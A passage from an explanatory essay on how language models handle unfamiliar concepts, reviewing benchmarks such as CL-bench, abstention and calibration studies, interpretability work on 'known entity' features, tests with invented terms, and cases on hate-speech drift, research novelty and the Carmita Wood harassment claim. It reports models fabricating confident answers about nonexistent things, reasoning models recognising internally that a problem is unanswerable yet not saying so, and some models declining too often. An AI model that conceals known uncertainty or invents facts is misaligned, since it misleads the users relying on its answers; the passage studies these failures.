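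### Learning from long documents

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger and harder test. Specialists wrote 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them, spending about 20 hours on each set. The documents average 10,400 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 English words.

To prevent models from relying on stored knowledge, the specialists invented some of the material, including a complete legal system for a fictional country. They also altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions, and used obscure or very recent sources, such as manuals for newly released products. Some of these sources could have been in a model's training data, but the precautions seem to have worked, because GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without the documents.

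The tasks fall into four categories:

| Category | What the documents contain | What the model has to do | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as fictional case law or a new financial instrument | Settle disputes, analyse finances, give advice | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | Rules of a new game, programming language, mathematical system or regulation | Apply the rules to particular cases | 566 | 23.7% |
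| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | Carry out or explain a procedure | 471 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, observations or a simulated environment | Find a pattern and use it | 199 | 18.1% |

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria covering facts, calculations, judgements, completeness and format. There are 31,607 criteria in total, an average of 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion. Grades from two other models matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded answers also found more than 90% of the grading accurate.

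GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of tasks, the most of the ten models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, and one answer could show several. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the documents, 62% misapplied something in them and 35% broke formatting instructions. The better models tended to ignore less, but all ten misapplied material at similar rates, between 60% and 66%. A model that can repeat an explanation but can't use the concept would likely misapply material, but so would a careless reader who understood everything.

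These ten models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra or other recent models may do much better, though newer models don't always improve on this test. GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1% of the tasks because it more often lost track of long chains of reasoning and violated explicit constraints. The small open model Qwen3.5-27B solved 14.1% of the same tasks in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

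### How much of the failure comes from new concepts

The score of 23.7% doesn't by itself show that models can't learn concepts from a prompt. It is low largely because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would solve only about 24% of tasks with 17 criteria.

Many of the tasks also contain no new concept. In one, the documents describe the software that controls a fleet of delivery drones, and a user wants to send hazardous cargo in gusty wind by calling a nonexistent function to bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the safe procedure it offered left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four criteria. The model had the concepts of a drone and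 a clearance but left out steps that the documents clearly required.

Across the whole benchmark, Zhong and colleagues separated criteria about the content of an answer from criteria about local rules, such as giving a particular warning label when a number is missing from a log. An answer that notices the missing number but omits the exact label fails. Local rules made up 55% of all criteria and content 23%, and the rest were unclear. In their run, GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual criteria. Among the 281 tasks it failed by a single criterion, three-quarters of the missed criteria concerned local rules.

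The researchers infer that most failures are near misses and that local rules are a key bottleneck, but their figures only partly support this. Those 281 tasks are about a fifth of the failures, and the average failed task missed about five criteria. GPT-5.1's pass rate averaged about 77% across the eight kinds of local rule in their breakdown and was 76% for all criteria, so it must have failed the remaining criteria about as often. The largest kind of local rule also includes handling edge cases, which is often part of applying a concept, as with the friend who buys the food. A failure there isn't necessarily a lapse in form.

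They then tried to fix this by having the model list the requirements in the documents, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. The lists covered 94% of the criteria about local rules, though the model hadn't seen those criteria. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The model could state nearly all the rules it had to follow and still, in most cases, fail to produce a fully correct answer. This is the gap between reciting a definition and using it, although the rules here are often quite ordinary.

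A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), suggests that models would score low even if every concept were familiar. Its tasks use material from everyday life, and one is to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. A summary by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, lists 405 tasks based on conversations, fragmented notes and records of people's activities. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of them. Reading bank statements requires no new concept, so a score this low can come from difficulty finding and combining scattered details.

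All the models for which Dou and colleagues charted scores by input length did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped by more than 20 points between the shortest and the longest. Long documents may also contain harder material, so length may not explain the whole drop. To isolate the effect of new concepts, researchers would have to pair each task with another of equal length and complexity that uses only familiar concepts. *WinoDict* had such pairs, but only for very simple concepts, and CL-bench, which has complicated new material, doesn't have them. CL-bench also has no human scores, because the specialists who wrote its documents already know the answers and other people might lack the background to understand the documents.

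The comparison in CL-bench most relevant to premise 2 is between two sets of legal tasks. In the first set, the documents are laid out like a reference manual, and the model has to find the right provision and apply it. All ten models solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the second set, the model has to advise on a complicated situation by identifying the parties, weighing evidence and reasoning from legal principles. Scores on this set were much lower, by more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the example of the guest register, where the written definition settles the daughter's case and leaves the friend's case to judgement. An explanation in the prompt is more likely to be enough when it contains a rule that decides the case than when the answer depends on why the rule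 exists.

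## Whether a model notices that a concept is missing

Premise 3 of the argument for distrust is that the model doesn't notice the gap in its knowledge and makes no allowance for it. Suppose someone asks what it means that a stablecoin has "depegged", and the model never learned the word. If the model says that it doesn't recognise the term but that, judging by "peg", the coin has probably lost a fixed exchange rate, then premise 3 is false and the user knows to check. But the model might instead say confidently that the issuer has chosen to let the price float, which is wrong but reads just like an answer from a model that knows the word.

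A model can know something, lack it and notice, or lack it without noticing. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish the last two, because it counts both "I don't know" and an invented answer as incorrect. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about entities drawn from a large database of facts. In its results, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. But Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma under 3%.

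### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer because one doesn't know. To judge whether a model abstains at the right times, researchers also need to know what it would have answered, so they make it answer everything in a separate run. Imagine a model that faces 100 new terms and may decline to define any of them:

| | Its definition is right, or would have been | Its definition is wrong, or would have been |
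|---|---|---|
| It answers | 25 | 35 |
| It declines | 5 | 35 |

The model declined 40 of the 100 terms. These included half of the 70 it would have got wrong, so 35 of the refusals were justified. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses a measure called effective reliability, which is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. With 25 right answers and 35 wrong ones, the model scores (25 − 35)/100, or −0.10. If it answered everything, it would score (30 − 70)/100, or −0.40. If it declined everything, it would score 0, the best of the three, but it would be useless. An abstention score therefore means little without the share of useful answers.

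Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If the model in the table gives 90% confidence for each of its 60 answers, it is badly overconfident, because only 25 (42%) are right. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not show the user which answers to believe. For example, a model that answers all 100 questions, gets 30 right and gives each answer 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which 30 definitions are right.

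Some studies measure calibration from the probabilities that a model computes for its possible answers, whereas Premise 3 concerns what reaches the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration of this kind doesn't by itself communicate anything to the person reading the answer, so the probabilities may be accurate without helping the user.

### How a model registers that a name is familiar

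Nothing in the input marks a word as new, so any sign that it is unfamiliar has to come from the model itself. Researchers have found such signs, mostly for the names of people and works.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities from a public database. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

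The researchers then looked at the list of numbers the model uses to represent the last piece of each name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. For each feature, the researchers computed how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They picked the features for which this difference was large in all four categories.

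One of these features responds to known names and another to unknown names. The "known" feature is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" one on "Turquoise Submarine", "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". The signal evidently depends on the whole name, since each of these contains familiar pieces. The researchers also tried 283 song titles released after the model's training, and the "unknown" feature was active more often on these, as they had expected. (They concede that some of the titles may have been in the training text.)

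A feature could accompany ignorance without affecting the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect of changing the features. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the interventions were large, about twice the size of the internal values they altered.

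Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that declining is the default. It seems to work like this:

1. Any text laid out as a user's question to an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A name the model has learned about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features.
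3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
4. An unknown name, such as the made-up Michael Batkin, suppresses nothing, so the apology goes ahead.

When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, including chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

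The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. For Karpathy, some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

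Lindsey and colleagues stress that this account is incomplete. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, which the simple account wouldn't predict.

Later work supports the distinction between familiarity and knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models of different sizes on 42 athletes that all the models registered as familiar. The number of athletes a model was reliable about rose with model size from 0 to 19, but none of the internal measures of familiarity tracked this improvement. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the familiarity signal as a measure of how often a model has encountered a name,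 not of whether its answer will be true.

However, fame doesn't seem to cause errors by itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that made them choose between two scientists. In every setting, they erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In one setting, Claude's error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The errors came from particular associations, for example between a scientist and an institution or award, that overrode a condition in the question. This also fits the Karpathy case, in which the paper was wrong but from the right field.

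### Why an old word with a new sense may raise no signal

If recognising a name switches off a model's tendency to decline to answer, recognising a word might do the same. Since 1795, "demonetization" has meant withdrawing a currency from use, according to the Oxford English Dictionary entry cited in *From sunblock to softblock* (2026). Online, it now also means that a platform stops paying someone for their videos. A model that had learned only the older sense would recognise the word and might not detect that it lacked the newer sense.

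This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues studied names, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same features respond to a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. But the other evidence points the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that old words with new senses were the least improbable kind of new word, so perplexity wouldn't reveal them either. Kim and colleagues excluded such words, but one of their examples of errors comes close. It is the Korean spelling of "TACO trade", a bet that President Trump will back down from a tariff threat. TACO is an acronym coined in 2025, but models take the Korean spelling to mean the food.

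The sentence around a word can still show that a model is missing one of the word's meanings. If a message complains that YouTube demonetized a cooking channel, the older sense of withdrawing a currency from use doesn't fit, and a model might infer that the word has another meaning. Context helps much less when the older sense almost fits, and users are also least likely to notice the mistake in those cases.

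A missing concept can be even harder to notice when the user describes it without naming it. A user might ask about "a digital token that a company promises to redeem for one dollar" instead of a "stablecoin". An educated reader in 1990 would have known every word in that description, so a model whose only warning is an unfamiliar name would get no warning. The description may give the model what it needs, but if it doesn't, the model will probably answer as confidently as it would about an ordinary voucher.

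### Tests with things that don't exist

A simple way to test whether a model notices that a concept is missing is to ask it about something that doesn't exist. One task in *HalluLens* (2025) uses natural-sounding names of nonexistent animals, plants and medicines, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", along with businesses, events and products that language models made up. Any description a model gives of one of these is false, so the test needs no reference answers. The score is how often the model accepts the thing as real.

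A fictional concept can be used to test whether a model notices that a concept is missing only if it is new to the model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates claims about newly invented entities from claims about fictional cities in films and games, because a model may well have read about those cities.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same towards nonexistent concepts as towards real but rare ones, and tend to fabricate information about both. This partly supports using invented concepts to study how models handle real ones. Models should respond similarly to a real term from after their training cutoff, since they have read little or nothing about it.

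The public saw a version of this test in 2025, when people discovered that typing a made-up saying into Google with the word "meaning" often produced an explanation. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the automated answer at the top of the results said that "You can't lick a badger twice" means you can't trick someone a second time. This is quite a good guess, and a person might interpret the phrase the same way, but the answer mistakenly presented it as an existing idiom. Android Authority noticed that the same results page reported finding nothing for the exact phrase. This was good evidence that the idiom was new, but the automated answer didn't use it.

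An invented term is harder to spot when it is hidden in a longer question about work. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical prompts, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The registry Steel.dev lists 13 techniques for making the nonsense, including plausible frameworks that don't exist and real mechanisms applied where they make no sense. The second version dates from early 2026 and, according to Arena, a company that compares AI models, covers more than 80 models from 16 providers. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time.

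These scores depend on how a model responds as well as on whether it notices the missing concept. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the test heavily rewards a flat refusal to engage. Its main evidence is that a model's score correlates almost perfectly (above 0.95) with how often its grades match those of any top scorer. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if the top scorers reject nearly all the nonsense, matching their grades is nearly the same as scoring well. But the complaint doesn't depend on this statistic, since a model that notices the problem, mentions it and then tries to help gets only partial credit. One of the top scorers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the three graders.

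A more serious problem here is that every prompt is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks, just as one that declined everything would do well on the HalluLens task. To show that a model can recognize which concepts it lacks, a test would have to mix invented terms with real ones from before and after the model's cutoff, and count the useful answers the model withholds as well as the false ones it avoids.

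### Whether reasoning helps

Evidence from 2025 suggests that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, catch fewer of their own gaps than other models do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, including ones with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. Training a model to reason made its abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Making models larger hardly helped.

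According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but often fail to say so. One likely reason is that developers train reasoning on problems that have answers, so models get practice at reaching a conclusion but little at withholding one.

The 2025 result doesn't apply to all later reasoning models, some of which often decline to answer. In KGHaluBench, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini declined 50% of the questions, its open model gpt-oss-20B declined 56%, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half. KGHaluBench considers these rates too high, so these models may decline too often.

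Whether a model notices a gap also depends on what is missing. If a problem leaves out a necessary number, a careful reader can discover this by working through it, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to do the same. But when the model lacks a concept, nothing is missing from the question itself. For example, a model that doesn't know what a stablecoin is might assume that it has a central bank, and reasoning longer may only produce a more thorough analysis of that bank's reserves.

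### What it costs to decline more often

If models guess too much, developers could train them to decline, and they need to remove the incentive to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and grading reward it, as an exam does when blank and wrong answers both score zero. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and declining scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing beats declining only when p is above one half. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalises wrong guesses for this reason.

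Training models to decline has a drawback, though, and results on the Korean words give an estimate of its size. Kim and colleagues tested three recent models, each on 46 to 55 words that appeared after its cutoff. Each cell gives the percentage of definitions exactly right, then the percentage only partly right.

| Model | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
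| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 / 15 | 42 / 28 | 70 / 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 / 15 | 42 / 27 | 65 / 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 / 7 | 17 / 26 | 52 / 17 |

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol always declined to define these words. When it saw only the word, it would give up 23 exact definitions in every 100 and avoid up to 62 wrong ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. When it saw the word in a sentence, it would give up 42 exact definitions and 28 partly right ones to avoid at most 30 errors. With web search, it would give up 70 exact definitions to avoid at most seven errors. The actual number of errors may be lower in each case, because the test marked an honest "don't know" as wrong. How often a model should decline therefore depends on the information it has, and a model that was cautious in every case would lose most of the benefit of an example sentence or a search. The samples are small, and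 the balance also differs between models, since Flash-Lite gained almost no exact definitions from the example sentence.

A model could avoid this drawback by declining only the questions it has no way to answer, but familiarity is a poor guide to which ones those are. If a model has never read about Michael Batkin, it can't work out his sport from his name. But it can sometimes guess a new word's meaning correctly from its parts, as with the more transparent Korean words. A model trained to decline whenever a word is unfamiliar would stop making these correct guesses. It would still answer questions about familiar words with new senses, where the training was most needed.

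"There is no such animal" is a fine answer about the invented Penapis lusitanica, but a model can't tell from a name alone whether a product is invented or was launched after its training. If it learns from tests like these to declare unfamiliar things nonexistent, it will also deny that real ones exist, much as models sometimes deny real events. The answer "I don't recognise this" would be true in both cases.

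The best answer about an unfamiliar term usually does more than decline. KGHaluBench recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. The model can also give its best reading of a new word or phrase and label it as a guess, so that the user gets a useful interpretation and knows to check it. For example, it could say that it doesn't know "You can't lick a badger twice" as an established saying, but that it might mean you can't fool someone twice. BullshitBench gives full marks only for clear pushback. It would probably count an answer that flags a problem and then carries on helpfully as a partial challenge, so a developer who trained for the top score would be training the model not to answer this way.

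## Judging a new case by the nearest familiar concept

Premise 4 of the argument for distrust is that a sound verdict requires the new concept, and that the nearest familiar one is not an adequate substitute. Anyone who lacks a concept can still reach a verdict by treating the new case as an instance of whatever it most resembles. Their reasoning from there may be faultless, but they are judging the case by the older concept's standards, which is why the newspaper reader of 1990 asks about a stablecoin's central bank.

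A model can make this mistake even when it interprets every word correctly, so tests of definitions don't detect it. The mistake shows up only when the model has to assess something.

### Carmita Wood's claim for benefits

*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells a case of this kind that is central to the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood worked at a physics laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor kept touching her and making sexual gestures in front of her. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor refused the claim, and Wood lost her appeal. In 1975 she turned to a women's discussion group and found that every member had experienced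 something similar. The group wanted to hold a public meeting about the problem and needed a name for it, so they chose "sexual harassment".

New York's rules on benefits already covered people who left work for "personal" reasons. A worker who left a job voluntarily and without good cause received no benefits. In 1975 a New York court upheld refusals to two other claimants who had left for "personal and noncompelling reasons" (*In re the Claim of Metz* and *In re the Claim of Wohl*, both in the legal database Counsel Stack). That standard makes sense for somebody who quits out of boredom. An official who put Wood in the same category and refused her benefits would have been applying the standard correctly.

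Fricker's explanation is that neither Wood nor the official had a suitable concept. Wood could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that also describes many ordinary annoyances at work. Fricker thinks even Wood couldn't fully make sense of the experience. Fricker calls this an injustice, not just bad luck, because women had little say in shaping the concepts that everyone used.

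Berenstain argues in *White Feminist Gaslighting* that Wood understood her situation perfectly well. At her hearing, Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as inferior, and described a party at which he had partly undressed her by force. She had also complained to his superior, without success. On this view, those in authority failed to take in what she told them, partly because they didn't want to. Berenstain adds that Black women had been describing and analysing such treatment by employers long before 1975.

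Berenstain's version makes the case a better model for the problem here, because the claimant can describe the facts and the judge misclassifies them. But it also weakens the case as evidence for premise 4, because officials who don't want to understand lack willingness rather than a concept. Everyone in 1974 also had the concept of assault, which covers undressing a woman by force. That concept leaves out the rest of Wood's experience, a long series of incidents that look minor individually and add up to a good reason for leaving her job only when somebody treats them as a single wrong.

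### How far a model resembles the official

A model that lacks a concept can go wrong in much the same way as the official did. It applies a familiar category competently, and the result looks like any other verdict, so nobody is prompted to check it. Berenstain's point about Black women's testimony also applies, since a model's training text may describe a thing many times without the label or the weight that would lead the model to apply the description to a new case.

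Few people in authority in 1974 could have explained sexual harassment to the official, but when a model lacks a concept, other people have usually written about it already. A user can therefore paste in an explanation, though CL-bench showed that this has limits. A model also has no motive to protect someone like the professor. The concept is usually missing because it appeared after the model's training cutoff, not because anyone was excluded, although the training text does reflect who got to publish.

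The most important difference may be that a model's training data covers far more kinds of case than any benefits official has read about, so the model is more likely to find a familiar concept that fits. Experiments are needed to measure how often models choose badly.

### Hate speech in new words

Online moderators have to keep up with new insults, such as "gammon", a word for ham that has become a political insult in Britain. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. They scored each year separately using F1, a number from 0 to 1 that rises when a model catches more hateful posts and falls when it raises more false alarms. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older associations,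 such as "gammon" with ham, because these appear more often in their training text.

A change in the mix of posts probably explains most of that fall. FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models, never correctly flagged a hateful post, yet its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that calls nearly everything harmless can improve like this only if more of the posts are harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 30%. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so F1 falls even if the model tells posts apart as well as before. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 rates of hits and false alarms, its score would still have fallen to about 0.64 in 2022. Its training data also ran to October 2023, so a training cutoff can't explain the fall.

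The same study comes closer to isolating the effect of new words in an experiment with 341 pairs of sentences from Zheng and colleagues' collection. The sentences in each pair are identical except that one has a new word where the other has an ordinary one. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9%. The new word must have caused these changes, but not necessarily because the model lacked the concept. Some changes may have corrected a mistake, and the two sentences may differ in meaning, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' translation test. Nobody can say how much of the 9% is due to newness without knowing how often a verdict changes when one ordinary word replaces another.

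Models also misjudge words that were in use long before the models were trained. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on three slurs that members of the targeted communities also use with pride. Community members labelled the examples, and no system's judgements reliably matched their labels. The study argues that definitions in the prompt can't solve this, because separating pride from abuse takes judgement about the context. A more recently trained model would have the same difficulty, since the words and their uses are not new.

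### Vaccine opinions before and during the pandemic

Before the era of chatbots, Müller and Salathé (2020) tested what can happen to a classifier's judgements when the subject changes. For *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, they collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020. People labelled 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. The researchers trained small classifiers on 1,600 labelled tweets from a period of about a year, then tested them on tweets from each later 90-day period.

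The oldest classifiers lost about a fifth of their initial score, mostly in an abrupt drop in early 2020. They did worst on negative tweets, which had changed more than positive ones. By late 2020, a simple classifier trained in August 2018 estimated average opinion 0.3 points higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, than one that the researchers kept retraining, and it missed the decline in support for vaccines. A more advanced classifier made a similar but smaller error.

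Müller and Salathé distinguish two possible causes. The meaning of the categories may have changed, so that the same opinion now belonged in a different one. For example, refusing a vaccine that was still being tested is not clearly the same attitude as refusing the measles vaccine. Or the categories may have stayed the same while people began to tweet about different things, in which case more examples would have been enough. They say that separating the two causes in practice is very difficult, perhaps impossible. The task also got harder for the human labellers, whose agreement fell from almost 0.45 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

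Older classifiers generally did worse than newer ones on the same tweets. But these classifiers had little information about vaccines beyond their training examples, whereas a modern language model is trained on text about many epidemics and many arguments over vaccine safety. The result shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens today.

### Whether a research idea is new

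Researchers increasingly ask models whether an idea is new, so novelty is a natural test of whether models substitute a familiar concept for a new one. Here, the familiar concept that might mislead the model is the closest earlier paper. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training. He removed any names the papers had coined, so the models had to judge new ideas described in familiar words. Each model could search earlier papers. It answered each question once in the ordinary way, as if advising a researcher, and once with just a yes or no on whether anyone had studied the question and a probability.

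| Model | Correctly judges the question unstudied (yes or no) | Says so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

A model that always answered "no" would score 100% in the first column. But the same six models were 89–99% accurate on a separate set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, so they can tell the two kinds apart.

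In their ordinary answers, the models mostly said that a question was open but described earlier work as having nearly answered it. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. Sol replied that researchers had substantially studied this, and cited a paper that covered other situations and used far more of each person's history. Of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered one of the 40 questions, 34 were wrong. The models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

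The closest paper seems to cause much of the trouble. On another set of open questions, Zyskind replaced it with a paper on the same general topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The fall was 14 points when the model remembered the missing paper from training and 47 points when it did not. This is about the most direct evidence of substitution available. The models' yes-or-no verdicts were right all along, so they had what they needed to answer. When Zyskind built the answers from those verdicts and from the models' own checks of the papers, Astra's share of plain statements rose from 8% to 95%.

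More capable models also have this problem. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones gave more accurate verdicts but had larger gaps between verdict and answer. They also remembered more of the earlier papers, but this didn't explain the pattern.

Other studies find that models judge novelty poorly for reasons unrelated to new concepts. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six models to judge ideas submitted to a conference after the models' training cutoffs. When a model was told that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, its choice could change on more than half of the pairs. The ideas and the model stayed the same, so a missing concept can't explain the change. Showing the model five related abstracts helped little. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) both found that models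 tend to give scores near the middle of a five-point scale, a calibration fault.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel and often preferred them, while human experts preferred the published ones and found many of the model-written ones narrow. When the model judges were asked specifically about narrowness, their ratings were closer to the experts'. They could evidently recognize a narrow question but didn't apply that concept until prompted.

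If missing concepts caused many of these errors, models should do worse on papers from after their training. Two studies tested this and found no such drop. In *NovBench* (2026), GPT-3.5 did about as well as other general models on papers from a conference held after its release, and scores hardly differed between papers from 2020 and 2023. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) used a 2024 model to judge mathematics papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026. The model scored 0.702 on these and 0.674 on older papers, probably because the copies of the recent papers were more complete.

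Training can even make a model worse at judging whether an idea was new when it was proposed. Zyskind gave current models ideas from 2021 and 2022 and instructed them to judge as of the original deadline. The models classified as already studied 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, but only 28% of those rated least novel. Many of the best ideas had since become well known, and the models apparently recognised them.

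### When the old concept is good enough

All this strongly supports an objection to premise 4. Most new developments recombine things people already understand, and someone who understands the parts can usually judge the whole. Courts often decide cases about a new device by asking which older device it resembles, and they would decide few cases if they had to wait for a new concept each time. Zyskind's questions were also new combinations, and frontier models nearly always recognised them as unstudied when he asked directly.

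The results on novelty don't settle how reliably models judge cases involving unfamiliar concepts, though, because a model can recognize that a question is unanswered without understanding the idea that will eventually answer it. Whether a paper already exists is also the same kind of fact for a new idea as for an old one, while other judgments depend more on the concept.

Suppose a stranger calls a man, using software that copies his daughter's voice, and says she has had an accident and needs money at once. The man sends it. A model trained before such software existed would call this fraud if someone told it what happened. It would be right, because the stranger lied to get money and the man paid because he believed the lie.

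Now suppose the bank refuses a refund because it says the father was careless, and he asks the model whether this is fair. Before software could copy voices, impostors rarely sounded like the person they claimed to be, so by that standard he wasn't paying attention. Now that it can, recognising a voice no longer shows who is calling, and the useful question is whether he had the chance to ring her back. A model can therefore need a new concept to answer one question about an event but not another.

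In Wood's case, a familiar concept led to the wrong verdict from the start. Later New York claims still turned on whether the worker had good cause to leave, but different facts counted. Pospis Law's *Court Upholds Unemployment Benefits Where Claimant Quit Due to Sexual Harassment* (2014) quotes a court that relied on a woman's account of "various and continuing incidents" and of a final one that made her quit. In another case, summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, it helped the claimant that she had reported an earlier harasser and that her employer's offer of a transfer was inadequate. Wood, too, could point to a long series of incidents, a complaint to a superior and a failed request for a transfer. These facts were most of her case if she left because of sexual harassment, but irrelevant if her reasons were personal. By the time of the later claims, New York officials also had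 decades of harassment law to guide them, so the contrast doesn't measure how much the concept alone would have helped Wood.

Wood's claim differs from the fraud because the new concept changes which facts are relevant. If the same facts decide the case under both concepts, the old one is adequate, even when nobody has a name for the new thing. If only a number has changed, such as the legal limit for lead in the blood, the model lacks a fact that someone can supply. But if the new concept makes the employer's response relevant, or the central bank irrelevant, a model using the old concept bases its verdict on the wrong evidence.

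The wrong concept can also keep whoever is judging from learning the relevant facts. An official who hears that someone left for personal reasons has no reason to ask whether she requested a transfer. Similarly, a model that treats a stablecoin as a pegged currency won't check who may exchange coins for dollars, and a user who doesn't know that this matters won't mention it.

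## Possibilities a model has never conceived

The official who filed Carmita Wood's claim under "personal reasons" chose from a list of explanations that left out the right one. Philosophers and economists have studied how far people's probabilities can be trusted when the right explanation is missing, and how those probabilities should change when people learn of it. Researchers have also begun to put language models in this position deliberately by training them only on text from before a chosen date.

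### Being unsure and being unaware

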